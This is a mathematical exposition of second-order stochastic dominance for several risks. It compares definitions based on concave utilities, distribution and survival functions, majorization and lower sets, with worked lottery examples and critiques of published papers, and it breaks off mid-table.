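# Second-order stochastic dominance for several risks at once: concave utilities, survival functions, majorization and lower sets

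## Second-order dominance for one risk, and why several risks are harder

Stochastic dominance is a family of rules for ranking uncertain prospects when little is known about the chooser's tastes. Under first-order stochastic dominance, one uncertain amount of money ranks above another if everyone who likes more money would prefer it. Second-order stochastic dominance requires this only of those who also dislike risk, so it ranks more pairs of prospects.

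For a single uncertain amount, second-order dominance has several equivalent definitions. But many decisions involve more than one risk. Bedard, Goeree and Sun (2023), in *Multivariate Majorization in Principal-Agents Models*, mention people who care about their health as well as their wealth. With several risks, the definitions are no longer equivalent and give different orders. Bedard and colleagues wrote that the literature contained no definition of second-order dominance for this case, and they proposed one. Both the claim and the proposal are easier to judge after reviewing the one-risk theory.

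### Definitions

A prospect X is an uncertain amount with known probabilities. Its distribution function F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, and its survival function S(x) is the probability that X exceeds x. With one risk, S(x) = 1 − F(x), so either function describes the prospect completely.

Expected utility theory represents a person's tastes by a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. The person picks the prospect X with the highest average utility, E[u(X)]. A utility is increasing if more is never worse, so it may have flat stretches. It is concave if its slope never rises, so an extra unit adds no more utility when the person has a lot than when they have little. Concavity is equivalent to risk aversion, which means never preferring a gamble to receiving its average for certain.

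"X dominates Y" means that X is at least as good as Y under the order in question. In the first-order sense, X dominates Y when its distribution function is nowhere higher, which means that X is never more likely than Y to end up at or below any given level. *PySDTest* (2023) lists two equivalent conditions. The first is that E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every increasing u. The second is that each quantile of X is at least as high as the matching quantile of Y, where a prospect's quantile Q(p) is the level it stays at or below with probability p. *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) uses survival functions to state the same rule, that X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any threshold.

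That is a lot to demand. Take three prospects:

- P pays 4 or 6 with even odds.
- Q pays 4 with probability ¾ and 8 with probability ¼.
- R pays 3 with probability ¾ and 7 with probability ¼.

P looks safer than Q and better overall than R, but it first-order dominates neither, because P never pays more than 6, while Q can pay 8 and R can pay 7.

### The equivalent forms of the second-order rule

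The second-order rule compares accumulated areas under the distribution functions. Let I(t) = ∫ F(x) dx, with the integral running from −∞ to t. This integrated distribution function equals E[max(t − X, 0)], the average amount by which X falls short of t. X dominates Y in the second order when I(t) is no larger for X than for Y at every t. For the three prospects the values are:

| t | P | Q | R |
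|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

I(t) is linear between the points where a distribution function jumps, so these rows are enough to show that P dominates Q and Q dominates R.

Hadar and Russell (1969) proved in *Rules for Ordering Uncertain Prospects* that this comparison of areas ranks one risk above another exactly when all risk-averse people agree on that ranking. Hanoch and Levy (1969) reached the result independently, according to *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013). In modern terms, X dominates Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every increasing concave u. With the square root as utility, P has an expected utility of 2.225, Q 2.207 and R 1.960.

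The reason is a short calculation. Suppose that all outcomes lie between a and b and that u is smooth. Integrating by parts twice gives

E[u(X)] = u(b) − u′(b)·I(b) + ∫ u″(t)·I(t) dt,

with the integral running from a to b. An increasing concave u has u′(b) ≥ 0 and u″(t) ≤ 0, so a smaller I(t) can only raise expected utility. For the converse it is enough to look at people who value money up to some cap t and are indifferent to anything beyond it. Their utility is min(x, t), which is increasing and concave, and its expected value is t − I(t). If all of them prefer X, then I(t) is lower for X at every t. Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, use this capped average as a practical test in an example with coin flips.

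Hanoch and Levy also gave a shortcut, which *Second-order stochastic comparisons of order statistics* (2020) restates. If the two distribution functions cross at most once, and X's is lower at first, then X dominates Y exactly when X's mean is at least as high as Y's. The distribution functions of P and R cross once, with P's higher only between 6 and 7. P's mean is 5 and R's is 4, so P dominates R.

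The rule can also be stated in terms of what is added to the better prospect to get the worse one. Guan and colleagues credit Strassen (1965) and the economists Rothschild and Stiglitz with the classical result that X dominates Y if and only if Y has the same distribution as X + Z for some Z whose average, given the value of X, is never positive: E[Z | X] ≤ 0. Z can be pure noise, a plain loss, or a mixture. P becomes Q if the outcome 4 is left alone and a coin toss adds or subtracts 2 whenever P pays 6. Subtracting a further 1 in every case gives R. The "if" direction is easy to prove, because a risk-averse person dislikes the noise and anyone who prefers more to less dislikes the loss. The theorem concerns only distributions, so Y need not actually arise by adding anything to X.

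Guan and colleagues show that a weaker condition on Z is enough. For each x, Z must have a non-positive average over the event that X is at or below x, whereas the classical condition requires a non-positive average at each value of X. Suppose X pays 4 or 6 with equal probability, and Z subtracts 1 when X = 4 and adds 1 when X = 6. The result is 3 or 7 with equal probability, which is riskier than X, yet Z fails the classical condition because its average is positive when X = 6. The two conditions characterise the same order, because a suitable noise term that meets the classical condition always exists as well. The weaker condition is easier to check for a given Z, such as an insurance contract.

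### Equal means and unequal means

Two versions of second-order dominance are in circulation, and the definitions for several risks inherit the difference. Everything so far concerns the general version, in which the better prospect may have the higher mean. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, dealt with pairs that have the same mean and asked when one of the two is more variable. They considered four answers:

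- Y is X plus noise with a conditional mean of zero.
- Every risk-averse person prefers X.
- Y has more weight in its tails.
- Y has the larger variance.

They proved that the first three describe a single relation, and that the variance describes another.

In this version, the area condition requires I(t) to be no larger for X than for Y at any t, and equal for both at the top of the range, b. Since I(b) = b − E[X] for X, and likewise for Y, the two means are equal. The term with u′(b) in the formula above then cancels, so the sign of the slope no longer matters, and all concave utilities rank X above Y, including the decreasing ones. A footnote in Rothschild and Stiglitz gives the converse. If all concave utilities rank X above Y, the means must be equal, because u(x) = x and u(x) = −x are both concave.

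Rothschild and Stiglitz prove the equivalence by showing that each condition implies the next. By Jensen's inequality, adding noise cannot raise the expected value of any concave utility. Applying the utility condition to the concave function −max(t − x, 0) for each t gives the area condition. The hardest step is showing that the area condition implies the noise condition. For prospects with finitely many outcomes, they build Y from X through a finite chain of mean-preserving spreads, each of which moves some probability outward from the middle while holding the mean fixed. A limiting argument extends the result to other prospects.

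P dominates Q in both versions. It dominates R only in the general one, because someone with the utility −x would prefer R. The equal-mean version therefore does not rank even a sure payment of 1 above a sure payment of ½. Bedard and colleagues require equal means in their definition of second-order dominance for one risk, and a matching equality for several. Under such a definition, first-order dominance no longer implies second-order dominance, an implication that readers of the finance literature would normally take for granted.

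Both versions leave many pairs unranked. For example, Q and a prospect that pays 3 with probability ⅓ and 6 with probability ⅔ both have mean 5, but Q has variance 3 and the other prospect has variance 2. A person who has no use for money beyond 4 prefers Q, which never pays less than 4, while a person who has no use for money beyond 6 prefers the other prospect. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that some two risk-averse people will disagree in this way whenever the difference in areas changes sign, and they conclude that lower variance does not guarantee lower risk. Variance is an even poorer guide when the means differ. An even chance of 10 or 20 dominates a sure 5 despite having the larger standard deviation, which contradicts the claim, reported as proved in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, that the dominant asset always has the smaller standard deviation.

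### Majorization, and why its direction flips

Mathematicians had studied the equal-mean comparison for lists of numbers long before 1970. One list majorizes another of the same length when it has the same total but is more spread out. In *Majorization*, Arnold (2007) defines x as majorizing y if their totals are equal and, for every k, the k smallest entries of x add up to no more than the k smallest entries of y. So (0, 1) majorizes (½, ½), because 0 ≤ ½ and both lists add up to 1. Arnold traces many of the key ideas to *Inequalities*, the 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya.

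Majorization also has equivalent forms that parallel those for risk. *Majorization and dynamics of continuous distributions* (2018) restates the theorem that x majorizes y exactly when Σφ(xᵢ) ≥ Σφ(yᵢ) for every convex function φ. (A function is convex if its negative is concave.) Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya also showed that this is equivalent to y = Tx for some doubly stochastic matrix T, a square matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to one. Such a matrix averages the entries of a list and leaves the total unchanged. Muirhead (1903) had already shown that this averaging can be done in steps, each of which transfers some amount from a larger entry to a smaller one.

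*A new look at the Hardy-Littlewood-Pólya inequality of majorization* (2021) links majorization to risk by treating a list of N numbers as a prospect that pays each entry with probability 1/N. The sum of φ over the list is then N times the expected value of φ. P becomes (4, 4, 6, 6) and Q becomes (4, 4, 4, 8). The running totals of the sorted entries are 4, 8, 14, 20 for P and 4, 8, 12, 20 for Q, so Q majorizes P. Transferring 2 from the 8 to one of the 4s turns Q's list into P's. For equally likely outcomes, Y's list majorizes X's list exactly when X dominates Y in the equal-mean sense. Without the requirement of equal totals, majorization becomes weak majorization, which *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type Orderings* (2011) connects with risk-aversion orders for equally likely outcomes. R's list (3, 3, 3, 7) has running totals 3, 6, 9, 16, each below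 P's, so the general version of dominance ranks P above R.

Majorization also applies to functions, but there the safer prospect majorizes the riskier one, the reverse of the direction for lists. For two non-decreasing functions on the interval from 0 to 1, f majorizes g if the area under f from 0 up to any point is no larger than the area under g, with equal areas over the whole interval. Applied to distribution functions, this is exactly the area condition of the equal-mean version, as Bedard and colleagues point out. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2026), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, prove that everyone with a concave utility prefers one prospect to another if and only if the distribution function of the preferred prospect majorizes that of the other.

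A coin flip between 0 and 1 and a sure ½ make the reversal visible:

| Description | Coin flip | Sure ½ | Which one majorizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of equally likely outcomes | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | Coin flip |
| Quantile function | 0 up to ½, then 1 | ½ throughout | Coin flip |
| Distribution function | ½ throughout, until it reaches 1 at the end | 0 up to ½, then 1 | Sure ½ |

Apart from single points, the quantile function of the coin flip is the distribution function of the sure ½, and vice versa. A prospect with no spread in its outcomes has a distribution function whose heights are as spread out as possible, since it jumps straight from 0 to 1. The coin flip's distribution function has height ½ at every outcome between 0 and 1. We can get it from the distribution function of the sure ½ by averaging the height at each x below ½ with the height at x + ½. This averaging is doubly stochastic,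 but it averages probabilities at different outcome levels, which pushes the outcomes apart.

Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in *Supplement to "Extreme Points and Majorization"*, state the general rule that majorization of lists agrees with majorization of quantile functions and is the reverse of majorization of distribution functions. Behind this rule is a duality between the integrated quantile function and the integrated distribution function. *Subdifferentials of Convex Operators Valued in the Space of Integrable Functions* (2025) recalls that the two are Fenchel conjugates, a pair of convex functions in which each determines the other. Conjugation reverses inequalities, so a prospect with a smaller integrated distribution function has a larger integrated quantile function. Readers of any definition that mentions majorization therefore need to know what it compares. Matrices of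 outcomes behave like lists, in that the riskier object ranks higher, whereas Bedard and colleagues compare functions built from probabilities.

### What changes with several risks

Now suppose the outcome of a prospect is a vector, such as wealth and health, with each component measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The distribution function F(x) is then the probability that every component of the outcome is at or below the matching component of x, and the survival function S(x) is the probability that every component is above it.

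With several risks, outcomes no longer have a complete order. The vector (1, 1) is better than (0, 0), but (0, 1) and (1, 0) are not comparable without some view on how much health is worth in money. Sorting, the first step in the definition of majorization, has no obvious counterpart here, and quantiles have the same problem. Even "the outcomes up to x" becomes ambiguous, because one can accumulate probability over the rectangle below a single point or over any lower set, meaning a set that, whenever it contains a point, also contains all points that are no larger in any component.

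With several risks, F(x) and S(x) also no longer add up to one, because neither includes outcomes that exceed x in one component and fall short in another. With one risk, it makes little difference which function a definition uses, provided that the integral runs in the right direction. Integrating F from the bottom up gives second-order dominance. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) explains that integrating S from the top down gives a different order, the one for people who like more and also like risk. For equal means, this order reverses the second-order ranking. With several risks, F and S hold different information, so anyone defining the order has to choose one. Bedard and colleagues chose 1 − S(x), which equals F(x) for one risk and in general exceeds it for two or more.

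Dependence between the components matters too. Two prospects can have the same distribution of wealth and the same distribution of health, but differ in whether good health tends to come with wealth. A person who cannot enjoy wealth without health will want the two to go together, while someone who can use either to make up for the other may prefer them to offset each other. The one-risk theory does not determine which of these attitudes counts as risk aversion.

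The one-risk area test works because checking the capped utilities min(x, t), one for each t, is enough to cover all increasing concave utilities. Kleiner and colleagues note that in several dimensions the basic convex functions, those that are not mixtures of others, are so numerous that they come arbitrarily close to every convex function. So no short list of test utilities covers the full class, and a definition based on integrals will generally describe a different class of people from one based on concave utilities.

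Four small lotteries on the unit square serve as test cases for each order that follows. The last three columns give F, S and F + S at the point (¼, ¾).

| Lottery | Outcomes | F | S | F + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) or (1, 1), even odds | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) or (1, 0), even odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (½, ½) for sure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | each of the four corners with probability ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

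All four have the mean (½, ½), so the difference between the general and equal-mean versions doesn't affect their comparison. In A, B and D, each component is a fair coin. The coins always match in A, always differ in B and are independent in D, so any ranking among these three must come from dependence alone. C has no risk, and each of the other lotteries is C plus noise with mean zero. From the one-risk case, we would expect C to dominate the other three, so a good first check on any proposed order is whether it ranks C above them.

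## First-order dominance for vectors: lower sets and orthants

For vector outcomes, even first-order dominance, which does not depend on attitudes to risk, splits into several orders. This matters for second-order dominance too, because several of its definitions add up probabilities over the sets that one of these first-order orders uses.

### Lower sets

With one risk, doing badly means ending up at or below some level, and with several risks it means ending up in a lower set. Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, gives an example from work by Duclos, Sahn and Younger on household spending and children's height for age. On a graph with spending on the horizontal axis and height for age on the vertical axis, each measure has a poverty line. Households below both lines fill a rectangle at the bottom left. Households below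 at least one line fill an L, made of a strip along the left side and a strip along the bottom. Both regions are lower sets, because a household in either one stays there if it becomes worse off.

Households below exactly one line do not form a lower set. A family below the income line but above the child height line leaves that group if its children's growth falters enough to put them below the height line too, even though the family is then worse off.

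The rectangle is a lower orthant, meaning all outcomes at or below a single point. The L is not, and most lower sets on a fine grid are not either. A grid with m levels of one attribute and n of the other has (m+n)!/(m!·n!) lower sets, counting the empty set and the whole grid. On a 10 × 10 grid that makes 184,754 non-trivial lower sets, of which only 99 are orthants. On the four corners of the unit square there are four non-trivial lower sets, and three of them are orthants. (Tarp and Østerdal (2007), in *Multivariate Discrete First Order Stochastic Dominance*, give three inequalities for this case, seven for a 2 × 3 grid and twelve for a 2 × 4 grid. Each of those counts is one too low.)

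### Three conditions that coincide

For prospects with finitely many outcomes, Martin Range and Østerdal (2019), in *First-order Dominance*, state the central theorem. The following conditions on X and Y are equivalent:

- No lower set is more probable under X than under Y.
- E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every increasing utility u.
- Moving probability from better outcomes to worse ones, in finitely many steps, turns X into Y.

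When these conditions hold, X dominates Y in the full first-order sense. In *Efficiency analysis for multivariate distributions*, Martin Range and Østerdal credit the equivalence of the first two conditions to Lehmann (1955) and to Levhari, Paroush and Peleg (1975), and trace the third to a theorem of Strassen (1965). Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977) studied the same order on general partially ordered spaces in *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*. Light uses the version of Strassen's theorem that also covers continuous prospects: X dominates Y if and only if the two can be paired so that, with certainty, X's outcome is at least as large as Y's in every component.

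The first two conditions coincide because every increasing function is a stack of upper sets. Suppose u takes the values u₀ < u₁ < … < uₖ. Then

E[u(X)] = u₀ + Σ (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁)·P(u(X) ≥ uⱼ),

with the sum running from j = 1 to k. Since u is increasing, the outcomes with u(x) ≥ uⱼ form an upper set, and its complement is a lower set. If no lower set is more probable under X, then no upper set is less probable, and every term in the sum is at least as large for X as for Y. On the corners of the unit square, for example, x₁ + x₂ equals the indicator of "not (0, 0)" plus the indicator of "(1, 1)". (An indicator is a function that equals 1 on a set and 0 elsewhere.) The converse is immediate, because the indicator of an upper set is itself an increasing utility. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) extends the argument to utilities with infinitely many values by approximating them with step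 functions of this kind.

The third condition implies the inequalities because moving probability to a worse outcome can carry it into a lower set but never out of one. The converse is a transportation problem. Outcomes that are more probable under X have a surplus, outcomes that are more probable under Y have a shortage, and probability can only move downwards. For any group of surplus outcomes, the smallest lower set containing them also contains every outcome their surplus can move to. Because this set is at least as probable under Y as under X, the shortages inside it add up to at least as much as the surpluses, so they can absorb the group's whole surplus. Since this holds for every group, the max-flow min-cut theorem guarantees that downward transfers can move all the surplus to the shortages. Tarp and Østerdal prove the converse directly, by starting from an arbitrary set of transfers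 and redirecting them until all of them go downwards.

Martin Range and Østerdal illustrate the theorem with three distributions f, g and h on a 3 × 3 grid. Eight downward transfers, moving a total probability of 0.24, turn f into g, so f dominates g. But f does not dominate h, because the lower set that contains every outcome except the best one, (3, 3), has probability 0.85 under f and only 0.82 under h. Someone who cares only about reaching (3, 3) therefore prefers h.

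If X is never below Y in any component and the two have the same means, they must be equal with certainty. By the pairing version of the theorem, full first-order dominance therefore never ranks two different prospects with equal means. The same is true with one risk. The test lotteries A, B, C and D are therefore all unranked.

### The two orthant orders

Checking every lower set is laborious, and with one risk it is enough to look at the distribution function. It is tempting to do the same with vectors, but there are two ways of doing it:

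- X dominates Y in the lower-orthant order if F(x) is no larger for X than for Y at any x.
- X dominates Y in the upper-orthant order if S(x) is no smaller for X than for Y at any x.

Full first-order dominance implies both orthant orders. Hamel and Kostner (2017), in *Cone distribution functions and quantiles for multivariate random variables*, attribute the difference between these two orders to the fact that the order on vectors is incomplete.

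On the corners of the unit square, the four non-trivial lower sets have these probabilities:

| Lower set | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) alone | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| everything except (1, 1) | ½ | 1 | ¾ |

A comparison of F uses the first three rows, and a comparison of S uses the last three. B is better than A by F, because B never leaves a person with nothing. The ranking reverses by S, because A, unlike B, can deliver both goods at once. D falls between them in both comparisons. The full order requires all four rows to agree, so it ranks neither A nor B above the other.

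Each orthant order thus assumes something about how the two goods combine. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) gives the utilities behind the upper-orthant order as products of non-negative increasing functions of each component, such as x₁x₂. Under these utilities, each good is worth more when there is more of the other. The expected value of x₁x₂ is ½ under A and 0 under B. For the lower-orthant order, the utilities are negatives of products of non-negative decreasing functions, such as −(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), so either good can make up for a lack of the other. The expected value of this example is −½ under A and 0 under B. Orthant orders can therefore rank prospects that differ only in the dependence between the goods, whereas full first-order dominance never does.

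*Bayesian Polarization* also shows that full dominance implies upper-orthant dominance, which implies one-risk dominance in each component, and that neither implication can be reversed. Martin Range and Østerdal's f and h show that lower-orthant dominance does not imply full dominance. At each of the nine grid points, F is no larger for f than for h, so f dominates h in the lower-orthant order. But h is more likely to produce the best outcome, so f does not dominate h in the full order.

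On a 2 × 2 grid, F and S between them cover all the lower sets, so requiring both orthant orders restores full dominance. That stops being true on larger grids. Consider two prospects with three equally likely outcomes each:

- V pays (0, ½), (½, 0) or (1, 1).
- W pays (0, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½).

V dominates W in both orthant orders, but someone who needs the two components to add up to at least 1 succeeds with probability ⅓ under V and ⅔ under W. The outcomes where this person fails, those with x₁ + x₂ < 1, form a lower set shaped like a staircase on the grid. Neither this set nor its complement is an orthant. The shipping problem fails for the same reason. Probability from V's outcomes (0, ½) and (½, 0) can be shipped only to (0, 0), which has room for the probability from only one of them.

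Martin Range and Østerdal warn that some authors, including Atkinson and Bourguignon, have used "first-order dominance" for an orthant order. Readers therefore need to check which sets a paper compares before relying on its results.

### What the Lean formalisation captures

Li (2025) makes such a mix-up in *Geometric Formalization of First-Order Stochastic Dominance in N Dimensions*, which attempts to formalize the theory in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof. Li defines dominance by comparing S at every threshold vector. The main theorem states that X dominates Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility for every utility that equals 1 when all components exceed their thresholds and 0 otherwise. The expected value of such a utility is S at the threshold vector, so the theorem is correct but adds little to the definition.

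The economic applications in the paper need much more, namely agreement among everyone with a non-decreasing utility. Li states this as a further proposition and acknowledges that the Lean code does not verify it. The supporting argument is that positive combinations of upper-orthant indicators can approximate any non-decreasing function. With one risk they can, up to a constant. With two they cannot. On the corners of the unit square,

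max(x₁, x₂) = 1[x₁ = 1] + 1[x₂ = 1] − 1[x₁ = x₂ = 1],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. No other combination of orthant indicators gives this function, so the minus sign is unavoidable.

Lotteries A and B are a counterexample. S is at least as high for A as for B everywhere, so A dominates B by Li's definition. But a person with the non-decreasing utility max(x₁, x₂) has expected utility ½ from A and 1 from B. The proposition is therefore false, and the formalisation captures only the upper-orthant order. Li's conclusion that all investors with non-decreasing utilities should prefer a dominant portfolio holds only for investors whose utilities treat the attributes as complements, as products do. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), a Lean formalisation of Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option, also compares upper orthants, with a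 small tolerance added.

Quantifying over all upper sets instead of upper orthants would be a repair that is simple to state but less convenient to work with. Inclusion–exclusion turns F into S at a given point, but it does not give the probability of an arbitrary upper set in one step.

### Orders from other families of sets

Upper sets and orthants are two of many families of sets that can define a dominance order. In the general scheme described in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* (Mosler and Scarsini, 1991), X dominates Y if every set in a chosen family is at least as probable under X as under Y. Expected utility is then at least as high under X for the indicators of those sets, their combinations with non-negative weights, and limits of such combinations. A larger family gives a more demanding order. The table applies the scheme to the families discussed here and omits constants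 from the utilities because they never affect a ranking.

| Family of sets | Utilities that must agree | Better of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| All upper sets | All increasing functions | Neither |
| Upper orthants | Products of non-negative increasing functions, and their mixtures | A |
| Complements of lower orthants | Negatives of products of non-negative decreasing functions, and their mixtures | B |
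| Convex upper sets | All increasing quasi-concave functions, and their mixtures | Neither |
| Half-spaces with non-negative weights | Increasing functions of one weighted sum, and their mixtures | Neither |

Levhari and colleagues studied the convex upper sets, which at first seem to capture risk aversion. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A utility is quasi-concave if, for every level, the outcomes at or above that level form a convex set, which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Using only convex upper sets allows more prospects to be ranked. For example, a prospect that pays (½, ½) or (1, 1) with even odds then dominates B. A convex upper set that contains both of B's outcomes, (0, 1) and (1, 0), also contains (½, ½) and (1, 1), and one that contains only one of B's outcomes still contains (1, 1).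 Everyone with an increasing quasi-concave utility therefore finds the new prospect at least as good as B. The full order does not rank the two, because a person who cares only about the larger component gets 1 from B and ¾ on average from the alternative.

But quasi-concavity restricts preferences over bundles received for certain, not how risk-seeking a person can be. The utility (x₁ + x₂)² is increasing and quasi-concave on the unit square, yet it gives the sure bundle C a value of 1 and the gamble A an expected value of 2. With a single risk, every increasing function is quasi-concave, so the order of Levhari and colleagues reduces to ordinary first-order dominance. Mosler and Scarsini also point out that the sum of two quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. Since the order is preserved when utilities are added, dominance also requires agreement from some people whose utilities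 are not quasi-concave.

A half-space here is the set of outcomes for which a weighted sum a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with non-negative weights, exceeds a threshold. Comparing the probabilities of all such half-spaces amounts to checking one-risk first-order dominance for every such weighted sum. Mosler and Scarsini mention that this order can be used to compare bundles of commodities when prices are not fixed in advance. It does not rank A and B because, with equal weights, A's total is 0 or 2 and B's is always 1, so neither total dominates the other.

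Hamel and Kostner propose a variant meant to remove the ambiguity between F and S. For each point z, they consider all the half-spaces w·X ≤ w·z, with non-negative weights w that are not all zero, and take the smallest of their probabilities. X dominates Y if this smallest probability is never larger for X. Comparing only the smallest probabilities is weaker than comparing all of them, although they describe the result as an intersection of one-risk orders. At z = (¼, ¼) the smallest probability is ½ for A and 0 for B, and at no point is it larger for B. So B dominates A, even though comparing the half-spaces one at a time gives conflicting rankings. The ambiguity also remains, because the ranking reverses if one instead takes the smallest probability that w·X is at least w·z and counts a larger value as better. At z = (¾, ¾), that probability is ½ for A and 0 for B.

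### Why comparing sets cannot express risk aversion

None of these orders ranks C above A, B and D, so they all fail the first check on a second-order definition. No other choice of sets would produce the order of all increasing concave utilities. Mosler and Scarsini state the underlying result for convex functions, that no family of indicators generates them.

Suppose some family of sets produced the increasing concave order, and let K be a non-empty set in that family. For every risk-averse person, a sure outcome z is at least as good as any gamble whose average is z. If z lies outside K, the sure outcome has no chance of landing in K, so the gamble must have none either. Suppose also that outcomes can lie anywhere in the plane, and pick any y in K. An even gamble between y and its mirror image 2z − y has average z, but it lands in K at least half the time. This is a contradiction, so no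 z can lie outside K. The family can therefore contain only the empty set and the whole plane, whose probabilities are the same for every prospect.

If outcomes are limited to the unit square, the mirror image may fall outside it, but the argument still works for any z in the interior if the gamble has suitable uneven odds. Every non-empty K must therefore contain the whole interior. Comparing such sets cannot distinguish a sure (½, ½) from a sure (¾, ¾), although every increasing concave order should rank them.

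The reason behind the algebra is that an indicator jumps. Someone who cares only about getting into K will gamble when just outside it, however averse to risk they are elsewhere. Concave utilities have no such jumps in the interior, and they arise when many indicators are added together in fixed proportions. With one non-negative risk, the capped utility min(x, t) is the integral of 1[x > s] over s from 0 to t, so its expected value is the integral of S(s) over the same range. Suppose the choice is between a sure ½ and a coin flip between 0 and 1. The sure payment has the higher S at thresholds below ½ (1 against ½) and the lower S from ½ up to 1 (0 against ½), so comparing S at each threshold does not rank the two. But the integral of S from 0 to t is at least as large for the sure payment at every t, because the lead it accumulates below ½ is never smaller than the deficit it accumulates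 above ½.

A second-order definition built from probabilities of sets must therefore compare totals, so that an advantage on some sets can offset a disadvantage on others. There is only one natural way to form these totals for a single risk, but there are more for several risks. One can integrate F or S over orthants, as in the second-degree lower-orthant order that Light takes from O'Brien and Scarsini, or add up the survival function over every lower set, as Bedard and colleagues do. Integrating along parallel half-spaces instead gives second-order dominance for weighted sums.

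## Agreement among all increasing concave utilities

The one-risk theory can be extended more directly by still requiring everyone with an increasing concave utility to agree, where utility now depends on the whole vector. X dominates Y in the increasing concave order when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every such utility u. Dropping "increasing" gives the plain concave order, which only ranks prospects that have the same mean in every component. The two orders correspond to the general and equal-mean versions for one risk.

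Concavity here means that u(½a + ½b) is at least ½u(a) + ½u(b) for any two whole bundles a and b. Concavity in each component separately is a weaker property. For example, the utility x₁x₂ is linear in each good when the other is held fixed, but it grows quadratically along the diagonal. Someone with this utility values lottery A at ½ and the sure bundle C at ¼. Yin (2019), in *Stochastic Orderings of Multivariate Elliptical Distributions*, lists a separate order for functions that are convex in each component and traces it to Mosler (1982). The corresponding order for functions concave in each component does not rank C above A, so it fails the first check on a second-order definition.

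Probabilists usually work with convex functions, so they rank the riskier prospect higher. Their convex order is the plain concave order with X and Y swapped. Their increasing convex order describes people who prefer more to less and also like risk, so converting it to the increasing concave order requires replacing X and Y by −X and −Y as well as swapping them.

### The coupling theorem

With one risk, X dominates Y exactly when Y has the same distribution as X plus noise and losses. This carries over to vectors without change. For prospects with finite means, X dominates Y in the increasing concave order if and only if both can be built together, on the same underlying chance events, so that

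E[Y | X] ≤ X in every component.

For the plain concave order the condition is E[Y | X] = X. Building two prospects together in this way is called a coupling.

Blackwell and Sherman proved versions of the theorem in the early 1950s, and Mosler and Scarsini credit the general result to Strassen (1965), who extended Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's theorem on majorization. Blackwell was interested in information. Chen (2025) explains in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid* that one experiment is more useful than another in every decision problem when the beliefs it leads to are more dispersed in the convex order. Beliefs are vectors of probabilities, and the best available payoff is a convex function of them, so dispersion helps the decision maker. The same theorem describes aversion to risk when the vectors represent wealth and health instead of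 beliefs and a concave utility replaces the convex payoff.

One direction takes a line. If E[Y | X] ≤ X and u is increasing and concave, then

E[u(Y)] = E[E[u(Y) | X]] ≤ E[u(E[Y | X])] ≤ E[u(X)].

The first inequality is Jensen's, applied separately for each value of X, and the second holds because u is increasing. For the plain order the second step is an equality, so u need not be increasing.

The other direction is harder, but for finitely many outcomes it comes down to a fact about linear inequalities. Let X take the values a₁, …, aₖ with probabilities pᵢ, and let Y take the values b₁, …, bₙ with probabilities qⱼ. A coupling is a table of non-negative numbers mᵢⱼ, the probabilities of getting aᵢ and bⱼ together. Its rows must add up to the pᵢ and its columns to the qⱼ, and the condition on the conditional mean requires Σⱼ mᵢⱼbⱼ ≤ pᵢaᵢ in every component for every i. (All of these conditions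 are linear in the mᵢⱼ, so a linear programme can search for the table.)

Suppose no such table exists. By Farkas's lemma, a system of linear inequalities without a solution always contains a combination that contradicts itself. In this case there must be numbers rᵢ and sⱼ, and vectors wᵢ with non-negative entries, such that

rᵢ + sⱼ + wᵢ·bⱼ ≥ 0 for all i and j, and Σ pᵢ(rᵢ + wᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ qⱼsⱼ < 0.

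Let u(z) be the smallest of the k values rᵢ + wᵢ·z. It is a minimum of planes that never slope downwards, so it is increasing and concave. The first inequality gives u(bⱼ) ≥ −sⱼ, and the definition of u gives u(aᵢ) ≤ rᵢ + wᵢ·aᵢ. Substituting these into the second inequality gives E[u(X)] < E[u(Y)]. So if there is no coupling, someone with this utility prefers Y, and X does not dominate Y.

The proof also shows that if X has k outcomes, we only need to check utilities that are the minimum of at most k planes. If X is a sure bundle, one plane is enough, so X dominates every random bundle whose mean is no higher than X in any component.

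Mosler and Scarsini mistakenly state the increasing case of the theorem for functions that are "increasing and affine", where affine means linear plus a constant. Increasing affine utilities only compare means, so A and B would dominate each other, although neither can be made from the other by adding noise. The theorem needs all increasing convex functions in their sign convention, which correspond to all increasing concave functions here. Affine functions are enough only to express the condition on the conditional mean.

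Two consequences will be useful later:

- If X and Y have the same mean, the two orders agree. When E[Y | X] is never above X and has the same average, it must equal X.
- An increasing concave ranking always splits into two steps. Let W be E[Y | X]. X is at least as large as W in every component, so X dominates W in the full first-order sense, and Y is W plus noise with conditional mean zero.

### The test lotteries

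C passes the first check. Since A, B and D are each C plus noise with mean zero, C dominates all three in both orders.

A, B and D are mutually unranked. Two utilities are enough to show this:

| Utility | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
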